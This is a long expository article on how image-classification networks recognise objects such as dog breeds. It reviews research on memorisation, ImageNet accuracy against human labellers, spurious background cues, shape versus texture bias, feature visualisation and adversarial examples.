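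A network that has memorised random labels still gives an answer for a new picture. To study where these answers come from, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels but different starting weights. As training went on, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures but disagreed more and more on new ones, while each network became more confident in its answers. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new pictures as well.

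This rules out the simple idea that the networks memorise by matching each new picture to the most similar training picture, all using the same measure of similarity. If they did, they would give the same answer, but their answers depended on their starting weights. With true labels, the networks must be picking up something that is really in the pictures, but their agreement doesn't show that it is the right thing. Twenty networks trained on Welsh springers that mostly stand on lawns could all agree because they had all learned to recognise lawns.

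A network that labels new pictures no better than chance may still have learned something useful. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes networks trained on random labels with data augmentation, in which the training program keeps altering the pictures, for example by cropping them. Most of the layers learned features useful for sorting real categories, and only the last few fitted the random labels. A score on new photographs therefore measures the performance of the whole network, and a network can score badly even when its earlier layers have learned useful features.

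### People and networks on dog breeds

In 2014 the organisers of the ImageNet competition compared people with GoogLeNet, that year's winning network. Each could give five labels per photograph, and an answer was counted correct if it included the official label. The main human competitor was Andrej Karpathy, then a student at Stanford, who described the comparison in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014). After practising on other photographs, he labelled 1,500 from the test set. He was wrong on 5.1% of them and GoogLeNet on 6.8%. A second person, who had practised less, was wrong on 12.0% of a smaller sample.

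Dog breeds caused much of the difficulty. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of Karpathy's errors to fine distinctions, such as those between dogs, monkeys or birds, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. They attributed another 24% of his errors to overlooking a label that was on the list, and 5% to seeing only 13 sample pictures for each label. With so few samples, someone might reject the right breed for a brown dog because all the sample dogs were black. GoogLeNet had more trouble than Karpathy with small or thin objects and with colour-filtered photographs.

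By early 2015 a network from Microsoft had an error of 4.94%, and people began to say that networks were better than humans at ImageNet. That claim rested mainly on one man's score. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on a more careful comparison. Five of the researchers trained themselves as labellers, with extra exercises on dogs, terriers, monkeys and other groups they found hard. They wrote a 400-page guide to the differences between labels, consulted the American Kennel Club's breed information and asked a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience to check difficult cases.

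They also changed the scoring, because many photographs have more than one correct label. A desk may have a laptop and a mouse on it, and ImageNet has labels for all three. An African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", which is a separate label. Three of the labellers reviewed 182,597 different predictions that 72 networks had made for 40,683 photographs, and marked each one right or wrong. They found that 18.2% of the photographs in ImageNet's own checking set had more than one correct label. Each person and network then had one guess per photograph, and any correct label counted.

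The five people labelled 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure.

| | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on ImageNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, a widely used network | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| FixRes, the best network tested | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate person (on ImageNet) | 91.9% | 91.1% |
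| Most accurate person (on ImageNet) | 97.3% | 96.5% |

FixRes had also been trained on a billion pictures from Instagram. It was about as accurate as the best people on the original photographs, but its score fell by almost six percentage points on the newer ones, while none of the five people's scores changed by more than one point. The networks had apparently learned something about the original photographs that didn't fully carry over to very similar ones. The people still made more mistakes on animals than on objects, particularly on dog breeds. On the 590 labels for objects, the best person was more than 99% correct on both sets, while the best network was 95% correct on the original set and 89% on the newer one.

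A network can be better than a person at sorting photographs and still lack most of the other abilities that go with a concept. A labeller who confuses a Welsh springer with a Brittany lacks practice with spaniels but still knows what a dog is, so it would be odd to conclude that the networks had a better concept of a dog than the people did.

### Errors in the labels, and accuracy since 2020

The official labels limit what we can learn from a score. Shankar and colleagues think the breed labels are fairly good, because they come from descriptions on the photo-sharing site Flickr, which the dogs' owners often wrote. So a breed label may be based on more than the votes of paid workers. But a mixed-breed dog may look just like a purebred, and then no photograph can show which it is.

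Russakovsky and colleagues found five mistakes in 1,500 photographs, but other checks found more problems. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 6% of ImageNet's checking set has label errors. They used a program to find suspicious labels, then asked people to choose between the official label and the program's suggestion. The estimates differ so much partly because the later one also counts photographs where both labels were right or people couldn't agree.

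Vasudevan and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined every remaining mistake made by a few of the best networks. Under scoring that allows several correct labels, those networks were more than 97% correct, about the same as Shankar's best labeller. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes turned out to be correct, but about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer, so faulty labels didn't explain all of them.

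In 2022 a network called CoCa matched ImageNet's single official label for 91.0% of photographs, and the problems with the labels leave limited room for improvement. By 2025 researchers were often using ImageNet as a quick check on networks built for other purposes. DINOv3, which Meta released that year, learned from photographs without any labels. The researchers then kept its weights fixed, trained only a final layer of class weight vectors on ImageNet's labels, and got 88.4% correct. The descriptions this layer used were already good enough to separate most of the breeds, though they had formed without labels showing which dogs belonged together.

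### The husky and the wolf

A high score can still come from the wrong cue. The best-known example is a classifier that told huskies from wolves by detecting snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built it to fail, though people often retell it as the story of a good network that was later found to rely on the wrong cue. *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) used it to test whether people would notice a bad classifier, and whether an explanation of its answers would help them.

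The researchers chose 20 training photographs by hand, so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on the output of an early layer of an existing Inception network, rather than training a whole network. An early layer responds to things like edges and patches of colour, which made snow especially easy to pick up. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" when there wasn't, regardless of the animal's colour and pose.

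The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf, and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked.

Next they saw the same photographs with explanations from a method called LIME. LIME divides a photograph into patches, hides different combinations of them and records how the classifier's answer changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results to identify the patches that contributed most to the answer. In these photographs, those patches showed snow.

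| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than a third of these students had been willing to trust a classifier that ignored the animal. They had seen two revealing mistakes, but a score of eight out of ten looked good enough. The experiment is evidence about people and explanations, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary networks use snow, since nobody arranges the backgrounds in ImageNet to mislead them.

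### Backgrounds in ordinary classifiers

Researchers have tested ordinary networks by keeping the object and changing the background, as Greene did with her pigeons. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom, Ilyas and Madry (2020) took ImageNet photographs from nine broad groups, including dogs, then cut out the objects and put them on backgrounds from other photographs. They also made pictures of the backgrounds alone.

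Networks could learn to name the group from the background alone much more often than the one time in nine expected from guessing. When Xiao and colleagues chose the most misleading background they could find for each object, they could make a network misclassify up to 87.5% of the objects it otherwise recognised. An ordinary change of background does much less harm. They also found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on the background. So accuracy is some evidence that a network uses the right cues, although it can't settle the question for any one breed.

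The background can be useful evidence. A person who sees a blurred shape on a grouse moor has good reason to think it more likely a gundog than a polar bear. Relying on the background becomes a problem when it can outweigh a clear view of the animal, or replace the animal altogether. Neuhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found that standard ImageNet classifiers could label a photograph of a hummingbird feeder "hummingbird" even with no bird near it, because so many of the hummingbirds in the training photographs were at feeders. The classifiers made much the same error as the pigeons that pecked at pictures of bicycles.

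The closest test with dog breeds uses artificial pictures. In *Spawrious*, Lynch and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make pictures of bulldogs, corgis, dachshunds and labradors in places such as a beach, a jungle and a snowfield. Breeds and places went together in the training pictures, but the researchers changed the pairings for the test, so a network relying on the place would give the wrong breed. They started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and tried several methods designed to stop networks from using such cues. None of the methods got more than 70% correct on the hardest version, with only four breeds to choose from.

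These networks had already trained on ImageNet's dogs and must have had features that could tell a corgi from a labrador, but the further training still made them rely on the background. For a Welsh springer, the useful test is to photograph the same dog on a lawn, on a sofa and in the snow, and see whether the network's answer changes. If it doesn't, the network has used the dog, but it may have used only the red and white hair and not the shape.

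## Cats with elephant skin: does the network use shape or texture?

An ordinary photograph of a Welsh springer shows both its coat and its build, so it can't show which of them a network is using. Researchers can test this with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNN is short for convolutional neural network), using 16 everyday categories such as cats, dogs, elephants and bottles. Their best-known picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Most people would call it a cat. A ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and the next most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan.

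Researchers still disagree about what this result means, partly because they have often treated three questions as one: which cue determines a network's answer when shape and texture conflict, which cue the network needs to recognise ordinary photographs, and whether it represents an object's overall shape at all.

### Which cue wins a conflict

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures. For an animal, the texture was a close-up of its skin or fur, and for an object such as a bottle, it was many bottles together. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the study recognised.

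The researchers combined the photographs by style transfer, a method that itself uses a neural network. For the cat, the program records the network's activations, which depend on where things are in the picture. For the elephant skin, it records only which features tend to occur together, regardless of where. It then gradually adjusts a third picture until its activations match the cat's and its features occur together as they do in the skin. The researchers made 1,280 pictures this way, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They excluded from the analysis the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category.

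Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The networks processed the same pictures, and the researchers converted their ImageNet labels into the 16 categories. The score was

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

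For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. Any other answer, such as "truck", doesn't count.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Another ten people had instructions to ignore the shape and click on the texture, and even they still showed a substantial shape bias.

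The researchers then tested whether different training pictures would make a network rely more on shape. They repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept most of the outlines but meant that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81%. Its five highest-ranked labels included the right one for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. The ordinary network's top-five accuracy on repainted photographs was only 16.4%. These results suggest that a ResNet-50 can learn to classify by shape, but can do well on ImageNet without relying on it much.

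Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three objections to the experiment. The texture in these pictures also carries colour and pieces of shape, since a "chair texture" contains recognisable bits of chair. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more of the picture than the object does. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

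The objection about the background has some merit. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control experiment in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette, on a white background. People still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* and found that removing the texture from the background consistently raised their shape bias. It did so by about as much as training on repainted photographs, even though it leaves the network unchanged.

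A more basic problem is that people often can't tell what the texture is supposed to be, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in a sample of pictures and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in the original pictures but only 0.29 for the textures.

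They also criticised the shape-bias score. A network that labels 8% of pictures by shape and 2% by texture gets the same score as one that labels 80% by shape and 20% by texture, though the second is far better at recognising both. And if researchers consider only a short list of categories, a network whose top label was "rabbit" may be counted as answering "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 labels, convolutional networks labelled an average of 4% of the original pictures by shape and 21% by texture, so most pictures got neither label.

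Kim and colleagues made new pictures, each meant to show one cue clearly, and scored networks by how high they ranked the correct label. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly even, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. But the categories were different (clocks and hourglasses for shape, strawberries and brain coral for texture), and the researchers had chosen them to be easy to recognise from that one cue. The new test measures how well a network can use each cue when it's clear, not which cue it would follow if both were in the same picture. The original finding about conflicts therefore still stands, though its size is doubtful.

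### Which cue recognition needs

A network can follow one cue over another when the two conflict, yet still recognise the object without that cue. Similarly, someone who finds a friend in a crowd by his red coat can still recognise him without it. So Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

They used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories. To weaken texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a filter that preserves strong edges. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into nine squares and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with 36 squares, each about 37 pixels wide, which is small enough to break up a face. They also removed the colour. Twenty people took part, this time choosing from written category names or a "not clear" button. The figures below are percentages of the accuracy on untouched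 photographs.

| | Texture smoothed | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

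The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only 28% when the squares were small. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. Most newer networks did better with the small squares, but MobileNetV3 kept only 22% of its accuracy.

Some of the improvement may come from newer training methods, which often blank out parts of the training pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this could prepare a network for shuffled squares. They also picked mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, so the results may not hold for harder ones.

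Jiang, Luo and colleagues objected in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (July 2026) that the comparison is fair only if each manipulation destroys the same amount of useful information. Shuffling 36 squares might destroy more than smoothing does, in which case the larger drop in accuracy wouldn't show that the network relies more on shape.

To put the damage on one scale, they needed a measure that didn't depend on the networks under test. They described each photograph with fixed formulas that record how much detail it has at different scales in 21 regions, then found the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in untouched photographs. On those combinations they calculated

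J = spread between categories / spread within categories

SDI = 1 − J_suppressed / J_clean

SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. The spread between categories is the sum, over all categories, of the number of photographs in the category times the squared distance from the category's average to the overall average. The spread within categories is the sum of the squared distances from each photograph to its category's average.

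Suppose one number describes each of four photographs, two of dogs and two of cats. The dog photographs have values of 1 and 3, and the cat photographs have 7 and 9. The category averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so the spread between categories is 4 × 3² = 36. Each value is 1 away from its category average, so the spread within categories is 4, and J is 36/4 = 9. After blurring, the dog values are 2 and 4 and the cat values are 6 and 8. The category averages are now 3 and 7, so the spread between categories is 4 × 2² = 16. The spread within categories is still 4, so J is 16/4 = 4. The SDI is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. An SDI of zero would mean that the categories were as easy to separate as before.

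Jiang and colleagues blurred the photographs to weaken texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, and compared the networks' accuracy where blurring and warping had the same SDI. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. The researchers concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

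This doesn't settle the question, because Jiang and colleagues changed the manipulations as well as the scale. They replaced the shuffled squares with warping, which leaves no cuts in the picture, and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur, which damages outlines too. A typical setting of the blur reduced one of their two measures of shape to 0.57 of its original value, while a typical setting of the edge-preserving filter in the earlier study had left the same measure at 0.86. So the networks may have done badly on blurred photographs partly because blurring removed some of the shape. The index also depends on the formulas used to calculate it, and two pictures with equal damage on the index may not have lost equal amounts of the information a network uses.

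Both studies support the view that ordinary convolutional networks depend heavily on fine local structure. The networks do much worse when that structure is cut up or blurred. Whether to call it "texture" or "local shape" is partly a matter of definition, since the curls on a spaniel's ear could be either.

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) tried to avoid these problems by using much simpler pictures. Small networks learned to tell squares from circles, but every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so the networks could use either shape or pattern. When Kayyam swapped the patterns, the networks classified the pictures by pattern. They also did better with the pattern alone than with the shape alone, so the two kinds of test agreed.

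Kayyam argues that the preference comes from the design of convolutional networks, whose units each start from a small patch of the image, and that more data won't remove it. But a network without convolution in the same experiment also did better with the pattern alone, so that design can't be the whole explanation. Stripes and dots may just be easier to learn than outlines in pictures 28 pixels wide.

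### Recognising things from disconnected parts

Neither kind of test directly shows whether a network represents an object as a whole. An outline is made up of many short edges, and a network could respond to them without representing how they fit together. The published abstract of Kayyam's *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* suggests that much of the dispute comes from confusing sensitivity to local contours with an understanding of global shape.

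Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't represent a whole dog unless the dog is tiny. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which no unit takes in more than a small square of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network calculates a score for each label from each square and averages the scores:

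y_j = (1/n) Σ_p w_j · x_p

Here x_p is the network's description of square p, n is the number of squares, and w_j is the class weight vector for label j. An average doesn't depend on the order of the squares, so the BagNet has no information about whether a dog's ears are on its head or beside its tail. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for a network like this, five separate wheels would be better evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

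On ImageNet, a BagNet using squares 33 pixels wide had the right label among its first five guesses for 87.6% of photographs. Squares 17 pixels wide gave 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Some of the most useful squares didn't show the object. The BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Repainting the photographs made small squares much less useful. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, a BagNet using squares 9 pixels wide got 70.0% on ordinary photographs. When trained and tested on repainted ones, it got only 10.0%, while a full ResNet-50 got 79.0%.

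So a network can score highly on ImageNet without representing the whole object, but ordinary networks might still represent it. Brendel and Bethge tested whether these networks behave like BagNets. They scrambled photographs into texture-like pictures that keep the local features but lose the layout, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

They also hid parts of a photograph one at a time, added up the changes in the score, and compared the total with the change when all the parts were hidden at once. If a network simply adds up evidence from separate parts, the two should be equal. For VGG-16, they nearly matched when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart. The match was worse for deeper, more accurate networks, so those networks combine distant parts to some extent. Some circuits in a network called InceptionV1 also depend on how a dog's parts are arranged.

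Yet a deeper network can also recognise an object from parts that don't fit together. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) took an ordinary ResNet-50 and found, for each of its 1,000 labels, the four patterns of activation near the end of the network that contributed most to the label's score. They then searched 11.5 million small crops from the training photographs for the one that best matched each pattern, leaving out any crop that the network already gave that label. They stacked the four crops in a column and ran the result through the network. For 911 of the 1,000 labels, the network gave the column that label.

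For "basketball", the network had labelled the four crops "jack-o'-lantern", "volleyball", "volleyball" and "horizontal bar". It labelled the four together "basketball", with a probability of 0.96. Adding up evidence could easily produce this result. Suppose the network averaged the following invented scores for the crops.

| | Basketball | Jack-o'-lantern | Volleyball | Horizontal bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
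| Crop 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Crop 2 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Crop 3 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Crop 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

"Basketball" ranks second on every crop but first on average, because each of the other labels scores high on only one or two crops.

The study is good evidence that a ResNet-50 doesn't need a connected object. It's weaker evidence about how the network normally recognises things, because the researchers searched a huge collection for crops that would work. A person might also guess the right answer from some of the columns. Two of the basketball crops showed a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall, and the network classified these two alone as "basketball" with a probability of 0.87.

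In one failure, the network labelled the "Alaskan malamute" column "Siberian husky", because the parts that most supported malamute supported husky even more. To make a column that the network labelled as a malamute, Herdt and Otero Baguer had to look for features that separated the two breeds.

### The same pieces, two animals

Doshi and colleagues tested overall shape most directly. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures in which both pictures contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged differently. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network that only counts local features can barely tell the two apart, because the pieces are the same.

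The 72 pairs of pictures covered nine kinds of animal, and a pair counted as correct only if the network got both pictures right. Random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81. The table also gives each network's accuracy on ImageNet when allowed one guess per picture.

| | Both animals right | Correct on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 5.5% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% | 76.1% |
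| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with captions | 77.8% | 75.0% |

The BagNets' low scores show that a network can't do well just by looking at the joins between pieces. The best networks, all vision transformers, came close to human performance. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and lets each patch draw information directly from any other, a process called attention. When Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in the middle layers of DINOv2 so that each patch could use only its near neighbours, the score fell sharply. Restricting attention to distant patches instead made little difference.

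In ResNet-50, the internal descriptions of pictures of a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces were more similar than those of two wolves made of different pieces, all the way to the last layer. In a high-scoring transformer called EVA-CLIP, the descriptions of the two wolves became more similar than those of the wolf and the elephant in the later layers.

Training on repainted photographs, which had raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network trained this way classifies the image by the cat's outline and not the elephant's skin, but it may be using scattered pieces of the outline rather than the overall shape. ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP network have similar designs and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but very different anagram scores. Kayyam may be right that convolution makes overall shape harder to learn, but the training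 also matters a great deal.

The anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background, though, and ResNet-50 trained almost entirely on photographs. SigLIP trained on captioned pictures from the web, which probably included many paintings. The unfamiliar style may therefore have caused some of ResNet-50's failures, so 16.7% could understate how well it represents the shape of a wolf in a photograph.

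### Dog experts and upside-down dogs

Cats and elephants have very different shapes, but Welsh and English springers differ mainly in coat and proportions. A network that relies on the coat is using a cue that breeders also use. If recognising a breed properly also means taking in the dog's proportions as a whole, we should ask whether people do that.

Psychologists often test for this kind of perception by turning pictures upside down, which leaves every detail in place but makes the spatial relations harder to perceive. According to *Comparing the face inversion effect in crows and humans*, this reduces people's recognition of faces by about 25% and of other things by only about 10%. Many psychologists think the difference arises because we recognise a face as a whole and most other things by their parts.

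According to *Body perception in chimpanzees and humans*, Rhea Diamond and Susan Carey reported in 1986 that turning pictures of dogs upside down made dog experts markedly worse at recognising them, as happens with faces, but did not have this effect on novices. Diamond and Carey proposed that the effect occurs only when the things share a basic arrangement of parts, as all dogs do, when they differ in how those parts are spaced, and when the viewer has enough experience to use those differences.

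If this is right, an expert's perception of a dog is different in kind from a novice's. But Rachel Robbins and Elinor McKone later failed to replicate the result, as *Beyond perceptual expertise* notes, and psychologists still disagree about whether experts ever see objects the way everyone sees faces. So it would be unreasonable to say that a network lacks the concept of a Welsh springer just because it doesn't take in the dog's proportions as a whole, since breeders may not either.

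The anagrams test sensitivity to how a dog's parts are arranged, which is more basic than sensitivity to fine proportions. Even a novice would notice if a photograph showed a dog's head and tail in the wrong places. A BagNet can't detect such a change if the small squares stay the same.

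## Images computed to make a network report a class

In all the tests described so far, researchers chose the pictures and recorded the network's answers. They can also start from a label and compute a picture that the network will give that label. The results give some idea of whether a classifier has stored anything that, like Kant's rule, could guide the drawing of a dog.

### Starting from a blank picture

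In training, the photographs stay fixed and the weights change. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did the reverse. They kept the weights of a trained ImageNet classifier fixed, started from a blank picture and changed the pixels to make this quantity as large as possible:

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here I is the picture, written as a list of numbers, and S_c(I) is the network's score for label c. The term ‖I‖² is the sum of the squares of those numbers, and λ sets how much weight it gets. Without this term, the program could keep raising the score by making the pixels more and more extreme.

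Backpropagation shows how the score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. The program changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score minus the penalty, then repeats the calculation. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, the score is three times the first minus the second, and λ is 0.5. From (0, 0) the best direction is (3, −1), and a step of half that length leads to (1.5, −0.5). The penalty makes the next step half as long, so it leads to (2.25, −0.75). The picture eventually settles at (3, −1), the list of weights. In a network with many layers, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the program must recalculate the directions at every step. It may also get stuck at a picture that no small change improves, even though better ones exist.

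Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score rather than the probability, because a label's probability also rises when the other scores fall. In the earlier example with three breeds, the Welsh springer had a score of 9.0 and a probability of 0.74. If its score stays at 9.0 and the other two drop to 5, its probability rises to 0.96.

Pictures computed this way for dog breeds show muzzles, ears and patches of coat several times, without forming a single whole animal. The program started from a blank picture, so the weights hold information about what these parts look like. The network may also have stored something about bodies, even though no whole body appears, because the program will add a second muzzle if that raises the score. But the repetition suggests that extra heads do little to lower a breed's score, which fits the evidence that ordinary convolutional networks often recognise things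 from disconnected parts.

### What the constraints contribute

The penalty on large values is a weak constraint. *Feature Visualization* (Olah and colleagues, 2017) showed that with no constraint, the program mostly produces fine noise that activates the network strongly. The paper describes several ways to suppress this noise. The program can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. It can shift, rotate or resize the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the network after the movement build up. Or it can use a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which details came from the classifier.

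*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that older methods still produced repetitive patterns for a ResNet-50 and for large vision transformers. Its own method records the activations that some real photographs of the class produce in several layers, then adjusts the computed picture until its activations have a similar spread of high and low values, rather than maximising the score. A picture with ten muzzles would have too many high activations to match. People in a user study found the pictures easier to understand than those from older methods. But if the result is a single tidy dog, the tidiness may come from the photographs and not from the network's weights.

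Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, expressed the compromise as a formula. They draw pictures with a probability proportional to

p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how common picture x is among natural images, s(x) is how strongly it activates the part of the network under study, and β sets the balance. Suppose 90% of pictures show grass, with an activation of 0, 9% show red and white blankets, with an activation of 2, and 1% show Welsh springers, with an activation of 5. If β is 1, about 49% of the pictures drawn will show Welsh springers and 22% will show blankets. A higher β gives more springers, and eventually strange pictures that activate the network even more. A lower β gives more grass.

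### DeepDream

DeepDream, which became famous in 2015 for pictures of clouds full of animals, came from the same method. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) started from a photograph and chose a layer instead of a label. The program then strengthened whatever the layer had already detected by maximising the sum of its squared activations. The slope of a² is 2a, so a unit with an activation of 3 gets three times the push of a unit with an activation of 1. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each step makes it look more like one. Early layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while later layers produced whole animals. So many of the animals in DeepDream pictures are dogs probably because ImageNet has 118 dog labels.

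Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from noise and computed pictures that a network would assign to a chosen label. Their pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, perhaps because the network had never trained on a picture of a dumbbell without someone lifting it. This is a good use of the method because it can reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought to test for.

### Changes too small to see

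By changing each pixel of a photograph only slightly, the program can often change the label without a person noticing any difference in the image. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. In a well-known case from 2014, a faint pattern changed a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) argues that even if the network processed the texture as gibbon-like, the panda's shape should have outweighed it.

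Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose that changing any one of a picture's 150,528 numbers by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes a label's score by 0.0001. If the program changes every number in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 15. In the example with three breeds, the two springers' scores differed by only 1.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.04, which is why ordinary noise does much less harm.

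Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used the following steps to test whether the network has learned meaningless quirks of its training pictures.

1. Take an ordinary training picture and choose a new label for it, either at random or by a fixed rule.
2. Compute a small change that makes an ordinary trained network give the picture the new label.
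3. Store the changed picture with the new label. To a person, it looks like the original picture with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these pictures only.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unchanged pictures with their true labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10 and with a version of ImageNet that has only a few broad groups.

| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on the ImageNet groups |
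| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% of CIFAR-10 images right. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random labels, it learned nothing that helped with new photographs. The labels here look just as wrong to a person, but the networks learned a lot from them.

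The strongest evidence comes from the fixed rule. Suppose it relabels every deer as a dog and every dog as a frog. All the training pictures labelled "dog" then look like deer, and what they share with real dogs is the faint pattern that the program added. A network that relied on muzzles and ears would call a real dog a frog. The new network got 43.7% of ordinary pictures right, so ordinary pictures of dogs must contain similar faint patterns that help to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, because they are useful for prediction but a small change can reverse them.

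Gabriel Goh found that the small changes in the random version also carry a little information of the kind people can see, enough to account for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed rule avoids this problem because the visible features point to the wrong label. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures, which shows that the explanation doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposed a rival explanation. If features share units, which is called superposition, a small change could disturb several features at once without being a real sign of anything. That might explain many adversarial examples, but it would still have to account for what the new networks learned from the relabelled pictures.

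People may be able to notice some of these cues. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reports that people did well above chance on most adversarial images when they had to choose which label a computer had probably given each one. Buckner also accepts that non-robust features are more than accidents of one training set.

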